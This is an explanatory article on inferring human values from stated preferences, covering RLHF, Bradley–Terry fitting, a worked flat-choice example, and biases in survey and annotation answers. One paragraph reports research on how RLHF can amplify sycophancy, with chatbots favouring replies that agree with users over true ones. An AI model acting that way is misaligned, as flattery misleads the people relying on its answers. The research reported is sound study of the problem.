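# Learning Human Values from Stated Preferences and Correcting for Bias

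## What it means to learn values by asking people

An AI system that acts for someone needs to know what that person wants. Methods for learning human values from stated preferences find this out by asking. A designer asks people questions and uses their answers to fit a rule that predicts which outcomes they consider better. A person may pick the better of two options, rate one option on a scale, rank a list, say how much weight one consideration should have relative to another, or describe what they want in a sentence. People make mistakes in answering, and some of these mistakes are systematic, so much of the subject concerns correcting for them to infer what people value from what they say.

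These methods try to recover a value function, which gives each option a number for how good it is to a person. Machine learning researchers call it a reward function. In the simplest kind, options differ on a few attributes, such as a flat's rent and its distance from work, and each attribute has a weight that sets how much it matters relative to the others.

### Asking and watching

A stated preference is what a person says they prefer when asked, and a revealed preference is what an observer infers from the person's behavior. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, measured both in the same young adults. Each participant had one minute to scroll through a mock news feed of eight posts and react to whatever caught their attention. The researchers counted these reactions as revealed preference. Each participant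 then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same kinds, giving more to the kinds they wanted in an ideal feed. Participants gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources but reacted about equally to high- and low-quality ones. The results from these 20 people can't show how common this split is, because the researchers kept only participants who showed it.

Economists have usually trusted behaviour over talk, because answers may not predict what people do and respondents may say what they think the questioner hopes to hear. One reason to ask anyway is that behaviour can also mislead. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, gives the example of a smart pantry that observes someone eating Doritos whenever they are within reach. Its software infers that the person prefers them. But the person may prefer healthier food and eat the Doritos out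 of habit, in which case keeping the pantry stocked with them serves the habit rather than the preference.

Most social media feeds rank posts by predicting what a user will click, share, reply to or linger over. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, audited Twitter's ranking with 806 users in February 2023. They mixed the first ten posts the algorithm would have shown each user with the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed, then asked users whether they wanted to see more posts like each one. Earlier experiments at Twitter had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed, which suggests that they prefer it. But when asked, users in the audit did not prefer the political posts it selected, and they said those posts made them feel worse about the other political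 side. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the posts by users' answers, anger and hostility fell, but users may have seen more posts that agreed with what they already thought.

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) said they held with the values expressed in their feeds. Users' own values correlated positively (0.30) with those in posts from accounts they followed, and negatively (−0.15) with those in posts the algorithm promoted. One plausible explanation is that people reply to posts they object to, and the algorithm counts those replies as signs of interest and shows them more such posts. X's published code weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted "favourite". Epstein and colleagues have not yet tested this explanation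 causally.

Asking is also practical when there is little or no behaviour to observe. A person who rents a flat once every five years provides few choices to learn from, and nobody can observe choices among options that do not exist yet.

One weakness of asking is that people are often bad at putting their preferences into words. A traveller who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington may get a non-refundable ticket with an enormous layover because they never thought to rule it out. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), which gives this example, tested the problem with 267 people and real money. Each person made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. One copy of the agent was given only the choices and another only the instructions, and each predicted what the person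 would pick in 13 new pairs. The agent with the choices was right 74% of the time and the agent with the instructions 71%, compared with 65% for an agent given no information about the person. As few as two well-selected choices were enough to match the accuracy of the written instructions.

The problem was how people wrote about their preferences. When Ellis and Huang had an AI model describe each person's preferences from the same 13 choices, an agent using that description reached 73%, so a written description could convey nearly all the information in those choices. People also had little idea which method served them better. Among those for whom it made a difference, 56% let the better agent decide for them, which is not significantly better than chance.

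These studies reach different conclusions partly because they measure success differently. Ellis and Huang scored both agents on further choices, which gives choice data an advantage. Milli and colleagues scored the feed on what users said. Judging whether statements or behaviour lie closer to a person's values first requires a standard for what counts as getting those values right, and neither experiment was designed to establish one.

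A designer also doesn't have to commit permanently to one source of information about people's values. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a feed that ranks posts by a set of weights on values such as humility or reputation. The weights can come from a user's past behaviour, a questionnaire, or sliders the user sets.

### From a value to a report and back

Every method of this kind assumes that a person has a value function and tries to learn it from their answers to questions. Each answer, or report, may be a choice, a rating, a weight, or a sentence. The learning system infers a learned value function from many reports, then uses it to judge options the person never saw.

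Inferring a person's values from their answers requires a respondent model, which describes how their value function leads to the answers they give. Suppose a guest rates a hotel 8 out of 10. The stay was good if the guest uses the whole scale, but mediocre if the guest never gives less than 7. The inferred value therefore depends on what the designer believes about how this guest rates. Designers can assume a respondent model or try to learn one from further data, but they cannot do without one. Even taking answers at face value assumes a model in which people report their values perfectly.

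The usual model assumes that people tend to pick the option they value more, and do so more reliably when the gap between the options is large. A single number, the rationality parameter, sets how closely answers follow values overall. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that using the same number for every person and question amounts to assuming that all departures from a person's values are random and equally likely everywhere. This assumption does not fit a person who errs in the same direction every time.

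The most widely used example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train chatbots. Annotators, usually paid, read two replies to the same prompt and mark the better one. The developer fits a reward model, a learned value function that scores any reply, to these comparisons and then trains the chatbot towards replies that score highly. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers adopted the method because nobody can write down a precise formula for a good reply, so they use comparisons instead. Comparisons also help because people can often say which of two poems is better even when they could not have written either. A drawback Lambert stresses in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* is that a single score has to combine helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste, along with the effects of the annotator's culture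 and the screen layout. RLHF is now one of several training stages. Developers can reward correctness directly where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, and they use preferences where there is no right answer to check.

By the definitions above, the comparisons annotators make in RLHF are stated preferences, because annotators answer a question about which reply is better and are seldom affected by the reply they choose. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) instead describes RLHF as resting on revealed preference theory, since the method infers values from observed choices.

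The first step can also fail. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, list three assumptions behind RLHF: that each annotator has a preference about the replies, that the task captures it, and that pooling the answers recovers the truth when annotators disagree. They think this is a reasonable approximation when annotators all understand the question the same way, have settled views, and use an interface that does not bias their answers. Plenty of annotation meets those conditions, especially when one reply is clearly better. But asking whether an answer about abortion is politically neutral may not meet them, and some annotators will answer without having had a view beforehand.

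### Noise, bias and slanted answers

If two chatbot replies are equally good, comparisons made without mistakes would split evenly between them. Real annotators sometimes misread a line or press the wrong button. If those mistakes favour each reply equally often, they are noise, meaning error without direction, and averaging many reports reduces it. The share favouring the first reply will typically differ from 50% by about five percentage points with 100 comparisons, and by about half a point with 10,000.

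If the annotators also lean slightly towards the first reply, perhaps because it is longer, they might choose it 53% of the time on average. This lean is a bias, an error in a consistent direction that averaging doesn't remove. In a sample of 100, the random slips hide it. In a sample of 10,000, the share settles near 53%, give or take half a point, and the designer confidently concludes that the first reply is better.

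| Comparisons collected | Typical random error | Expected share with no bias | Expected share with a 3-point bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 points | 50% | 53% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 50% | 53% |

More data has made the wrong answer look more certain. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which analyses how raters' condition while they work affects their judgements, considers a shift of the same size, from 0.50 to 0.53. It argues that neural networks can often tolerate a good deal of random mislabelling, but a reward model is likely to absorb a consistent shift, and further training of the chatbot can then make the shift more visible.

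There is some evidence that annotators' errors are systematic. If inconsistent annotators erred purely at random, dropping them should barely change average ratings. When Ghafouri and colleagues dropped the most inconsistent annotators, mean ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale, and the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The dropped annotators may also have held different values from those who stayed, so error may not explain all of the change.

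People can give misleading reports through random or systematic error without intending to. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) examines an unintended systematic error in which annotators favour replies that agree with the opinion in the prompt over replies that are true. It conjectures that this bias is strongest when people rate answers to prompts they wrote themselves.

People can also slant a report in their own favour. Suppose two flatmates are looking for a place together, and an assistant averages the weights they give to rent. One thinks rent should count 60 out of 100 and expects the other to say 40. If she answers honestly, the average will be 50, but if she says 80, it will be the 60 she wants. She knows her own values and misreports them because the averaging rule rewards it. Unlike someone who makes an honest error, she can also adapt to attempts at correction. If she learns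 that the assistant marks down high numbers, she can say 100.

### Ana's flat

Ana is looking for a flat on her own, so she isn't competing with a flatmate over the choice. She cares only about rent and commuting time, and asks an assistant to choose for her. When the assistant asks how to weigh them, she says rent should count 80 and commuting 20. It then shows her pairs of flats, each with a cheaper one further from work and a more expensive one closer, and asks which she would take. Her choices suggest weights closer to 60 and 40.

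The difference is large enough to change where Ana lives. Suppose the assistant scores every flat from 0 to 100 on each attribute, with 100 for the lowest rent or the shortest commute. A cheap, distant flat scores 80 on rent and 20 on commuting, while a more expensive one near her office scores 50 and 70. The distant flat wins by 68 to 54 under the weights Ana stated, but the near one wins by 58 to 56 under the weights her choices suggest.

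Both sets of weights come from stated preferences, since she has not signed a lease. But a choice between two particular flats is closer to the decision she will actually face than a number attached to the word "rent", which is one reason to trust the choices. She may also never have had to put a figure on an hour of her time. However, 80 to 20 may be her considered view, formed with her bank balance in mind, while a short journey looks tempting whenever it appears next to a long one.

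Research on people in Ana's position gives some support to both readings. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between hypothetical homes to rent that differed on nine attributes, and then asked how much weight they had put on each attribute. The average correlation between the stated weights and the weights fitted to the choices was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another. Decision scientists who were told the design had predicted 0.44. The average correlation was lower for choices between films, at 0.57, and individuals' accuracy in these studies ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance.

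So Ana probably knows a fair amount about how she chooses, but that doesn't resolve the disagreement. A correlation can be high even when someone exaggerates, as long as the exaggeration keeps the pattern, and Ana has the order right. Morris and colleagues' participants also reported on choices they had just made, whereas Ana gave her weights before choosing. And the researchers judged accuracy against the fitted weights because they were asking whether people know how they choose, not whether they choose in line with what they value.

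Drivers in southern California have faced a trade-off much like Ana's, between money and time on the way to work. *Valuing Time and Reliability* (Brownstone and Small, 2004) reviewed studies of two motorways where commuters could pay a toll to use faster lanes. The drivers' choice of lane implied that they valued an hour saved on the morning commute at $20 to $40, while their answers to hypothetical questions implied about half that or less. Ana's stated weight on commuting is likewise half the weight her choices suggest.

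Brownstone and Small offer two explanations. The first is that the survey answers may be wrong because drivers misjudge time. Drivers estimated the time they could save at about twice the real figure. If a driver remembers a 10-minute delay as 20 minutes, a survey question about a 20-minute delay will bring to mind a 10-minute one, and the answer will put the value of time at half what it is on the road. The second is that drivers may plan to take the free lanes, leave home too late, and pay the toll to get to work on time. In that case their behaviour includes the cost of bad planning, and the survey answers may be closer to what they think an hour is worth. Brownstone and Small lean towards using observed choices to plan roads, because planners need to know what drivers will do, but they say they cannot be certain which kind of data deserves more trust.

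Unlike a road planner, Ana's assistant has to pick one flat. She told it 80 and 20, but her choices suggest something like 60 and 40, so it has to decide which numbers to rely on.

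## How answers and weights become a value function

Ana gave her assistant two kinds of answer, stated weights and choices between flats. Designers also use ratings and written reasons. Each kind carries different information and needs its own calculation to turn it into a value function.

### Comparisons and ratings

A pairwise comparison, in which a person picks the better of two options, is easy to answer but shows only which option they prefer. Ranking several options produces comparisons faster. Ranking four flats gives a person's preference in all six pairs, and picking only the best and worst gives it in five.

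To learn how far ahead an option is, designers make use of people's inconsistency. If Ana picks flat A over flat B every time, A could be slightly better or much better. If she picks it six times out of ten, the two are probably close in value. The Bradley–Terry model turns this idea into a formula. Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Bradley and Terry proposed it independently in 1952, as *Bayesian Bradley-Terry Framework for Ranking Multi-Indicator Entities* (2026) recounts. The chance that a person picks option a over option b is

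P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (V(a) − V(b))))

where V(a) and V(b) are the values of the two options and β is the rationality parameter. When β is zero, the chance is 50% whatever the values are. When β is very large, the person almost always picks the better option. With β at 1, a lead of 0.5 in value gives a 62% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, describes the formula as an approximation and not as a claim that human values really are single numbers.

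In terms of log-odds, the same formula is simpler: the logarithm of the chance of picking a divided by the chance of picking b equals β times a's lead in value. Leads add up, so log-odds must too. If Ana picks A over B 62% of the time and B over C 62% of the time, she should pick A over C 73% of the time. If she picks A over C only half the time, no set of values fits all three results exactly. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that an exact fit exists only when the log-odds sum to zero around every loop of comparisons, such as A to B to C and back to A. It adds that a steady liking for familiar formats can pass this test even if people don't value those formats on reflection.

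Ratings give a number for each option, so a single pair of ratings indicates the size of the gap between two options. But it is hard to know what a point is worth, as with the hotel guest who never gives less than 7. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, suggest putting two ratings into the Bradley–Terry formula as if they were values to get a graded comparison. A 4 against a 3 on a five-point scale becomes a 73% preference, but 80 against 60 on a hundred-point scale becomes near certainty, even though the person may mean the same thing. The designer therefore has to decide how to rescale the ratings first, and that decision is part of the respondent model.

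### Fitting values to comparisons

To fit the model, the designer runs the formula backwards and looks for the values that make the observed answers as probable as possible. The likelihood of a set of values is the probability of all the answers together, which is the product of the probabilities of the individual answers. Products of thousands of small numbers are awkward to handle, so computers usually minimise the negative logarithm instead:

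Loss = −(sum over all comparisons of ln P(chosen over rejected))

As *From Approximation to Emergence* points out, this is logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, applied to differences in value.

A computer can start with arbitrary values and improve them in small steps. For each comparison, it raises the value of the chosen option and lowers the value of the rejected one, with larger adjustments when the current values made the choice less likely. The adjustment is nine times as large if they gave the chosen option a 10% chance than if they gave it a 90% chance. RLHF uses the same loss, but a neural network computes the value of each reply from its text. Adjusting the network for one comparison also changes its scores for similar replies, so it can score replies that no annotator has seen.

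The formula contains only differences between values, so adding 10 to every value changes none of the predictions, and even unlimited comparisons cannot determine how high the values should be overall. Statisticians usually choose values that sum to zero. This is harmless when an assistant only has to choose the best flat on a list. But the assistant cannot tell from comparisons among those flats whether Ana likes them all or would rather stay where she is. To find out, it has to include her present home among the options.

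The comparisons also have to link the options together. *ResponseRank* (2025), which proposes a way to learn how strong preferences are, restates the classical condition for a fixed set of options: a chain of wins must lead from every option to every other. If annotators only compare poems with poems and computer programs with programs, their answers cannot be used to rank a poem against a program. If one option never loses, raising its value always improves the fit, so it has no finite best value. Designers usually penalise extreme values to prevent this.

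The answers also don't determine the scale of the values. Doubling every value and halving β leaves every probability unchanged. So a person who cares a great deal but answers carelessly gives the same pattern of choices as one who cares less but answers carefully.

### Ana's weights from her choices

Let r be the value to Ana of €100 off the monthly rent, and c the value of 10 minutes off her commute. Suppose the assistant has asked her enough questions to establish that she is split 50–50 between saving €200 and saving 30 minutes, and that she takes €100 over 10 minutes 62% of the time.

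An even split means the two options have equal value, so 2r = 3c. The log-odds of a 62% choice are ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.5. With β at 1, this is the difference in value between €100 and 10 minutes, so r − c = 0.5. Solving the two equations gives r = 1.5 and c = 1. Scaled to sum to 100, the weights are 60 for rent and 40 for commuting.

The even split determines the ratio of the weights for any β above zero, but the 62% determines only the product of β and each weight. With β at 2, the same answers would give weights of 0.75 and 0.5, which are still in a ratio of 60 to 40. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), which uses this model to personalise AI systems, removes the ambiguity by requiring the weights to sum to 1. Ana's weights are then 0.6 and 0.4, and β is 2.5. This is only a convention for writing the result down, and it does not measure how strongly she feels about her flat.

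The fitted weights can now predict choices Ana has not made. Suppose rents on her list run from €800 to €1,200 and commutes from 20 to 60 minutes. The near flat from the earlier example then costs €1,000 and is 32 minutes from work, while the distant one costs €880 and is 52 minutes away. The distant flat saves her €120, worth 1.8, and the near one saves her 20 minutes, worth 2. The near flat scores 0.2 higher, so the model predicts that she would pick it about 55% of the time. The assistant would recommend it, but with little confidence that she would agree on any given day.

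Conjoint analysis is based on asking people to choose between whole options and inferring the weights from their choices. Market researchers use it to find out what buyers will pay for. They describe products by their attributes, vary several attributes at once, and ask people to choose, rate or rank the products. Many versions fit a separate value to each level of an attribute. The first 10 minutes off Ana's commute could then be worth more than the fourth 10 minutes, whereas a single weight for commuting would make them worth the same.

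The researchers also choose the combinations so that attributes do not move together. In real listings, cheap flats tend to be far from the centre. If every €100 saved came with exactly 10 more minutes of travel, Ana's choices would depend only on r − c, and the researchers could not work out r and c separately, however many choices she made. *The Missing Coefficients* states the general requirement that the differences between the options vary in as many independent directions as there are weights.

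### Asking for the weights

How much rent matters to Ana's choice depends on how much rents differ. If every flat in the city cost the same, rent would not affect her choice at all, however short of money she was. Accepting the 80 and 20 she stated would be simpler for the assistant, but those weights may not account for how much rents differ.

Swing weighting deals with this by stating the ranges. The assistant asks Ana to imagine the worst flat on her list, which costs €1,200 and is 60 minutes from work, and to say which attribute she would first improve to its best level. That improvement gets 100 points, and she scores the other one against it. If saving €100 is worth 1.5 to her and saving 10 minutes is worth 1, as in the previous calculation, then cutting the rent by €400 is worth 6 and cutting the commute by 40 minutes is worth 4. She should therefore give rent 100 points and commuting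 about 67, which rescale to weights of 60 and 40. If rents ran only from €900 to €1,100, the same values should produce weights of 43 for rent and 57 for commuting.

Ana may have chosen 80 and 20 because she was thinking of the whole city, where rents differ by €1,600 and commutes by an hour. For someone with values of 1.5 and 1, those ranges are worth 24 and 6, a ratio of 80 to 20. Her two sets of answers would then express the same values, and the assistant would have made the mistake by applying her weights to a shorter list.

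The assistant can check by asking again and giving the ranges. If she still says 80 and 20, then her answers conflict, because her stated weights make €100 worth 40 minutes of commuting, but her choices make it worth 15.

The likelihood measures the conflict. Suppose Ana answered each of the two questions 100 times. Weights of 80 and 20 can account for her even split only if β is so low that she answers almost at random. With the best-fitting β, those weights predict that she takes the money 55% of the time in one question and 53% in the other. Her actual answers are about eight and a half times as probable under the fitted weights of 60 and 40. This is evidence against the stated weights as a description of how she chooses, but it isn't overwhelming, because a low β can account for much of the disagreement between a person's weights and their choices.

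### Whether people know their own weights

Psychologists have long doubted that people can report such weights. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. In some of the experiments, people did not know that something had influenced their response. On this view, when Ana says rent matters most, she may be offering a plausible theory about people like herself.

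Several studies in the 1970s and 1980s tested this by comparing stated weights with weights fitted to choices. Morris and colleagues think those studies misjudged people's self-knowledge because they assumed that everyone adds up all the attributes according to their weights. But someone may take the cheaper flat and ignore everything else, including how much cheaper it is. A weighted sum describes that person's choices badly, so a researcher who relies on it may wrongly blame poor introspection. In Morris and colleagues' own experiments, only 40% of participants chose in the way the older studies had assumed.

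Morris and colleagues therefore fitted several models to each participant's choices. One used the full weighted sum, and the others included shortcuts such as deciding by a single attribute. Participants also said which shortcuts they had used, but they described their method less accurately than they described their weights. In the home studies, 35% and 36% identified the right combination of shortcuts, and 47% did for films, where guessing would have given 17%.

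The headline correlations are higher because about half the participants in the home studies used only one attribute and could score perfectly by naming it. Without these participants, the average correlations for homes fall only slightly, to 0.75 and 0.82. Morris and colleagues also measured the absolute gap between stated and fitted weights, which would reveal whether people got the pattern right but exaggerated it. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average gap was 0.13 and 0.12 for homes and 0.21 for films. These averages include attributes that people knew they had ignored, so they may understate the error on the attributes people used.

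Participants might also have inferred their weights from the choices they remembered making, as an outsider could from seeing those choices. To test this, the researchers showed each participant's choices to an observer and paid the observers, but not the participants, for accuracy. The participants were still more accurate, with average correlations 0.17 higher than the observers' for homes and 0.25 higher for films. This suggests that people know something about their own weighing that their choices do not reveal to others. People with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, which is evidence against the possibility that participants relied on memories of past decisions instead of observing how they decided.

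For a designer, the results support asking people for weights, at least when the attributes are as explicit as they were here. Participants saw the attributes in a table, and the researchers had told them at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. People rarely shop for a home under those conditions. Morris and colleagues expect that people could find it harder to report unlisted influences, such as a pleasant smell in the hallway, and may be unwilling to admit to social prejudices.

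### Adding written reasons

Choices and weights both depend on a list of attributes, but respondents who write out their reasons can mention a consideration that the designer left out. Written reasons can also reveal different motives behind the same choice. For example, one household may install solar panels to protect the climate and another to cut its bills. However, reasons seldom come with numbers, and someone has to interpret them.

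In *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (2024), Liscio, Siebert and colleagues combined people's choices in a survey on energy policy with the reasons they gave. The survey was held in 2020 in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. Its 1,376 participants each divided 100 points among six policies, such as letting the municipality take the lead or leaving energy to the market, and 876 of them explained at least one choice. Annotators had marked the values each explanation mentioned, and the researchers used the five most frequent: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation, and self-determination.

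The simplest method used only the points. The researchers began with a table showing which values were relevant to which policies, based on what participants as a whole had written. To score a value for one person, they added up the points that person gave to the policies it was relevant to. If someone gave 10, 20 and 30 points to the three policies linked to leadership, leadership scored 60. They then ranked the scores to estimate the person's priorities.

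Another method counted how often a person mentioned each value and ignored the points. Three more used the reasons to correct the ranking based on points. One broke ties in favour of the values a person had mentioned. The other two edited the table for each person. For example, if someone supported a policy and mentioned cooperation but not cost-effectiveness, such a method could remove the link between cost-effectiveness and that policy in that person's table.

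To compare the methods, two evaluators read a participant's points and explanations and judged which of two values mattered more to that person. When the evaluators agreed, combining all three corrections matched their judgements 2.64 times as well as using the points alone. Counting mentions did nearly as well as the combination.

The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of using the written reasons. The starting table linked cost-effectiveness to every policy, so the points-based method ranked cost-effectiveness first for everyone, whatever they had chosen. That method would have compared better with a better table. The evaluators were also an unreliable standard, since they agreed on only 45% of the 269 comparisons they both made. Nobody asked the participants whether the rankings were right.

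Giving priority to reasons is also a philosophical choice. Liscio and colleagues adopt the view that if people value something and deliberate about it, it will appear in the reasons they give. Nisbett and Wilson's work is a reason for caution, because a fluent explanation may have had little to do with the choice. When points and reasons conflict, Liscio and colleagues would ask the participant about it. They simulated a system that would first question the people whose two rankings differed most, but it improved the estimates no faster than picking people at random.

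### Learning what the values mean

Ana's attributes have units, but values such as comfort and safety do not, so a system needs a way to measure how comfortable each option is before it can learn how much comfort matters to someone. In recent work on value systems, the system first learns a scoring function for each value, called the value's grounding, and then learns each person's weights on those scores.

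Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues illustrate the structure with two routes across a city. The short route through the centre scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. A traveller who counts efficiency twice as much as sustainability gives the short route a total of −5.6 and the motorway −5.4. The motorway has the better total, despite being less efficient, because it is much better on sustainability. As with Ana's rent, the weights can't be interpreted without knowing the units of the scores.

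The system learns the scores, which capture what each value means, from stated preferences. These are graded comparisons on one value at a time, such as how much more sustainable one route is than another. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that if a chain of comparisons links all the routes, an exact fit recovers the true scores up to a constant. The system then infers an agent's weights, which capture how much each value matters to the agent, from the preferences revealed by its behaviour. It does this by inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for the rewards that would make the observed behaviour the best available.

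They tested the method on simulated agents. In a burning building, firefighters weighed professional practice against saving lives no matter what, and the system recovered their weights to within about 0.002. On a map of Shanghai's roads, it reproduced the drivers' routes perfectly but got some of their weights wrong. One driver gave no weight to sustainability, 0.33 to comfort and 0.67 to efficiency, but the system estimated 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Roads that save fuel also tend to save time, so both sets of weights lead to the same routes on this map. The error could matter on a new road where saving fuel takes longer.

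These experiments used 7,000 to 10,000 graded comparisons for each value, far more than one person could give, but pooling people's answers reduces the burden on each of them. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that learns one set of scores for a whole society and sorts its members into groups that share weights. The system alternates between assigning each member to the group whose weights best predict that member's comparisons and refitting the scores and weights, using the Bradley–Terry model throughout. As it learns to act, it collects answers about the new behaviour it produces.

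Those further questions made a large difference. In the firefighter simulation, an earlier version that learned only from a fixed set of comparisons predicted 91.5% of the agents' preferences in new pairs, but firefighters that acted on what it had learned were incompetent. The version that kept asking questions predicted 96.8% and acted almost as well as a system given the true scores. In a harder driving simulation, it predicted 90.8% but found only four to six groups, although the researchers had created 14 different sets of weights.

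The evidence from real people comes from a simpler precursor, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025). It used a Swiss survey in which 388 train travellers each chose between two routes nine times. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and the interval between trains. A single set of weights matched 80.7% of a traveller's choices on average, and three sets, one for each group of travellers, matched 84.5%. The largest group, about 262 people, put nearly all its weight on comfort. About 88 people cared mostly about time and 38 about cost. The system had no data on why people were travelling, but business travellers were overrepresented in the time group and shoppers in the cost group.

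That pattern makes the groups more believable, but the weight on comfort is doubtful. The researchers defined a more comfortable route as one with fewer changes and a shorter interval between trains. In 28% of the pairs, neither route was better on both counts, and they let the system determine which was more comfortable. The system could then label the chosen route as more comfortable and attribute the choice to comfort. The researchers suggest this may be one reason the single set of weights rested entirely on comfort.

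All three systems assume that people largely agree on what each value means and differ in how much weight they give it. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail. For instance, some people use "fairness" to mean a balance of give and take, and others use it to mean an equal division of work. If two coworkers disagree about a rota for that reason, a system that assumes a shared meaning may give one of them a lower weight for fairness.

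## How reports depart from what people value

Two coworkers who mean different things by "fairness" can each answer a question about it the same way every year, while someone with no view may answer differently every week. Collecting more answers will average out the guesses but won't resolve the coworkers' difference in meaning. A designer therefore needs to know how an error affects the data as well as how common it is. Most of these errors involve no dishonesty, and people who slant their answers on purpose pose a separate problem.

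### Answers with no opinion behind them

People often answer questions they have no opinion about, either to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse, whose work Ghafouri and colleagues draw on, found that people's answers to several political questions were only weakly related to their earlier answers.

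If people without a view guess at random, they weaken a result without reversing it. Suppose 100 annotators compare two replies. Sixty have a view, and 48 of those prefer reply A. The other 40 guess, and half of them pick A, so A wins by 68 to 32. With β at 1, the Bradley–Terry formula gives A a lead of 0.75, compared with 1.39 if only the people with a view are counted. But people without a view may use a shortcut rather than guess. If all 40 pick the longer reply, and B is longer, B wins by 52 to 48.

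Changing an answer does not prove that someone had no opinion. Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studies how chatbots should use what they remember about users, compared the same pairs of replies again after three days. Across 75 comparisons, they preferred the same reply 68% of the time. They did so 74% of the time when they had first called their preference strong and 59% when they had called it slight. In a sample this small, 59% is not clearly better than guessing.

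Yet we would also expect 68% agreement from people with real but moderate preferences. Someone who picks the reply they prefer 80% of the time will pick it both times in 64% of cases and pick the other reply both times in 4%, so their two answers will agree 68% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model already allows for this much inconsistency.

### Preferences that depend on the question

Sometimes a person has relevant thoughts about a question but has never combined them into a preference. They form one while answering, from whatever comes to mind, which psychologists call a constructed preference. For example, an annotator may find the same cautious chatbot reply about a celebrity balanced one day and evasive another. Both reactions reveal something about what the annotator cares about, but neither is a settled preference.

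Small features of a question can determine which considerations come to mind. People respond differently to a treatment with a 90% survival rate than to one with a 10% mortality rate, although the two are the same. They may choose option A over option B but then rate B higher. An option's position also affects people's choices. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and none mentioned position as a reason.

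Whether such effects become noise or bias depends on how the designer collects the answers. If each reply appears on the right half the time, a preference for the right-hand side will mostly cancel out. If every annotator reads the same slanted instructions, all their answers will lean the same way, and nothing in the data will show it. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth learning from. They worry that a reward model may also learn from features of the context, such as surface wording, that have nothing to do with the person's values.

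Economists ran into a related problem when they asked people what they would pay to protect the environment. In the embedding effect, the value people put on something depends on whether they consider it alone or as part of a larger set. Suppose Ana says, in answer to three separate questions, that she would pay an extra €100 a month for a balcony, €100 for a lift and €100 for a second bedroom. For a flat with all three, she might pay only €150 more a month. An assistant that adds up her separate answers would overestimate her limit by €150. People also tend to value an item more highly when they are asked about it first.

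This is not all Ana's error, because her budget is limited and one improvement can make another less useful. If that explains her answers, they are accurate, and the mistake is to use a value function that adds them up. But if she named each €100 without thinking about what else she would have to pay for, her answers overstate what each feature is worth to her.

Annotators can also disagree because they read the question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that repeating the question won't reveal this, because each annotator may apply their own reading consistently. The resulting disagreement looks to a designer like a difference in values. Training a separate reward model for each annotator would preserve a misunderstanding that clearer instructions might have removed.

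### Answers that cost nothing

Hypothetical bias is the gap between what people say they would pay and what they do pay when the money is real. Researchers in environmental economics, marketing, transport and medicine have all studied it, and Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding Hypothetical Bias*, were able to analyse 131 studies. People usually overstate what they would pay, but estimates of the average vary widely:

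| Meta-analysis | Average overstatement |
|---|---|
| *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* | Stated amounts 3.2 times actual ones |
| *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* | Stated amounts twice actual ones |
| Schmidt and Bijmolt, in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* | 21% |

Part of the difference may come from what people were valuing. The 21% is for consumer goods, and people have more practice at deciding what to pay for a coffee machine than for a protected wetland. Averages of ratios are also sensitive to extreme results. If nine studies found a ratio of 1.3 (a 30% overstatement) and a tenth found a ratio of 20, the average would be about 3.2.

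If people overstated what they would pay by the same percentage for every good, the ranking of the goods would not change. But Schmidt and Bijmolt found a larger bias for more expensive products and for speciality goods. Even a uniform bias distorts trade-offs between a good and money. Someone who would really pay €67 a month to cut 10 minutes from their commute would say €81 if they overstated by 21%. Weights of 60 for rent and 40 for commuting would then become 55 and 45.

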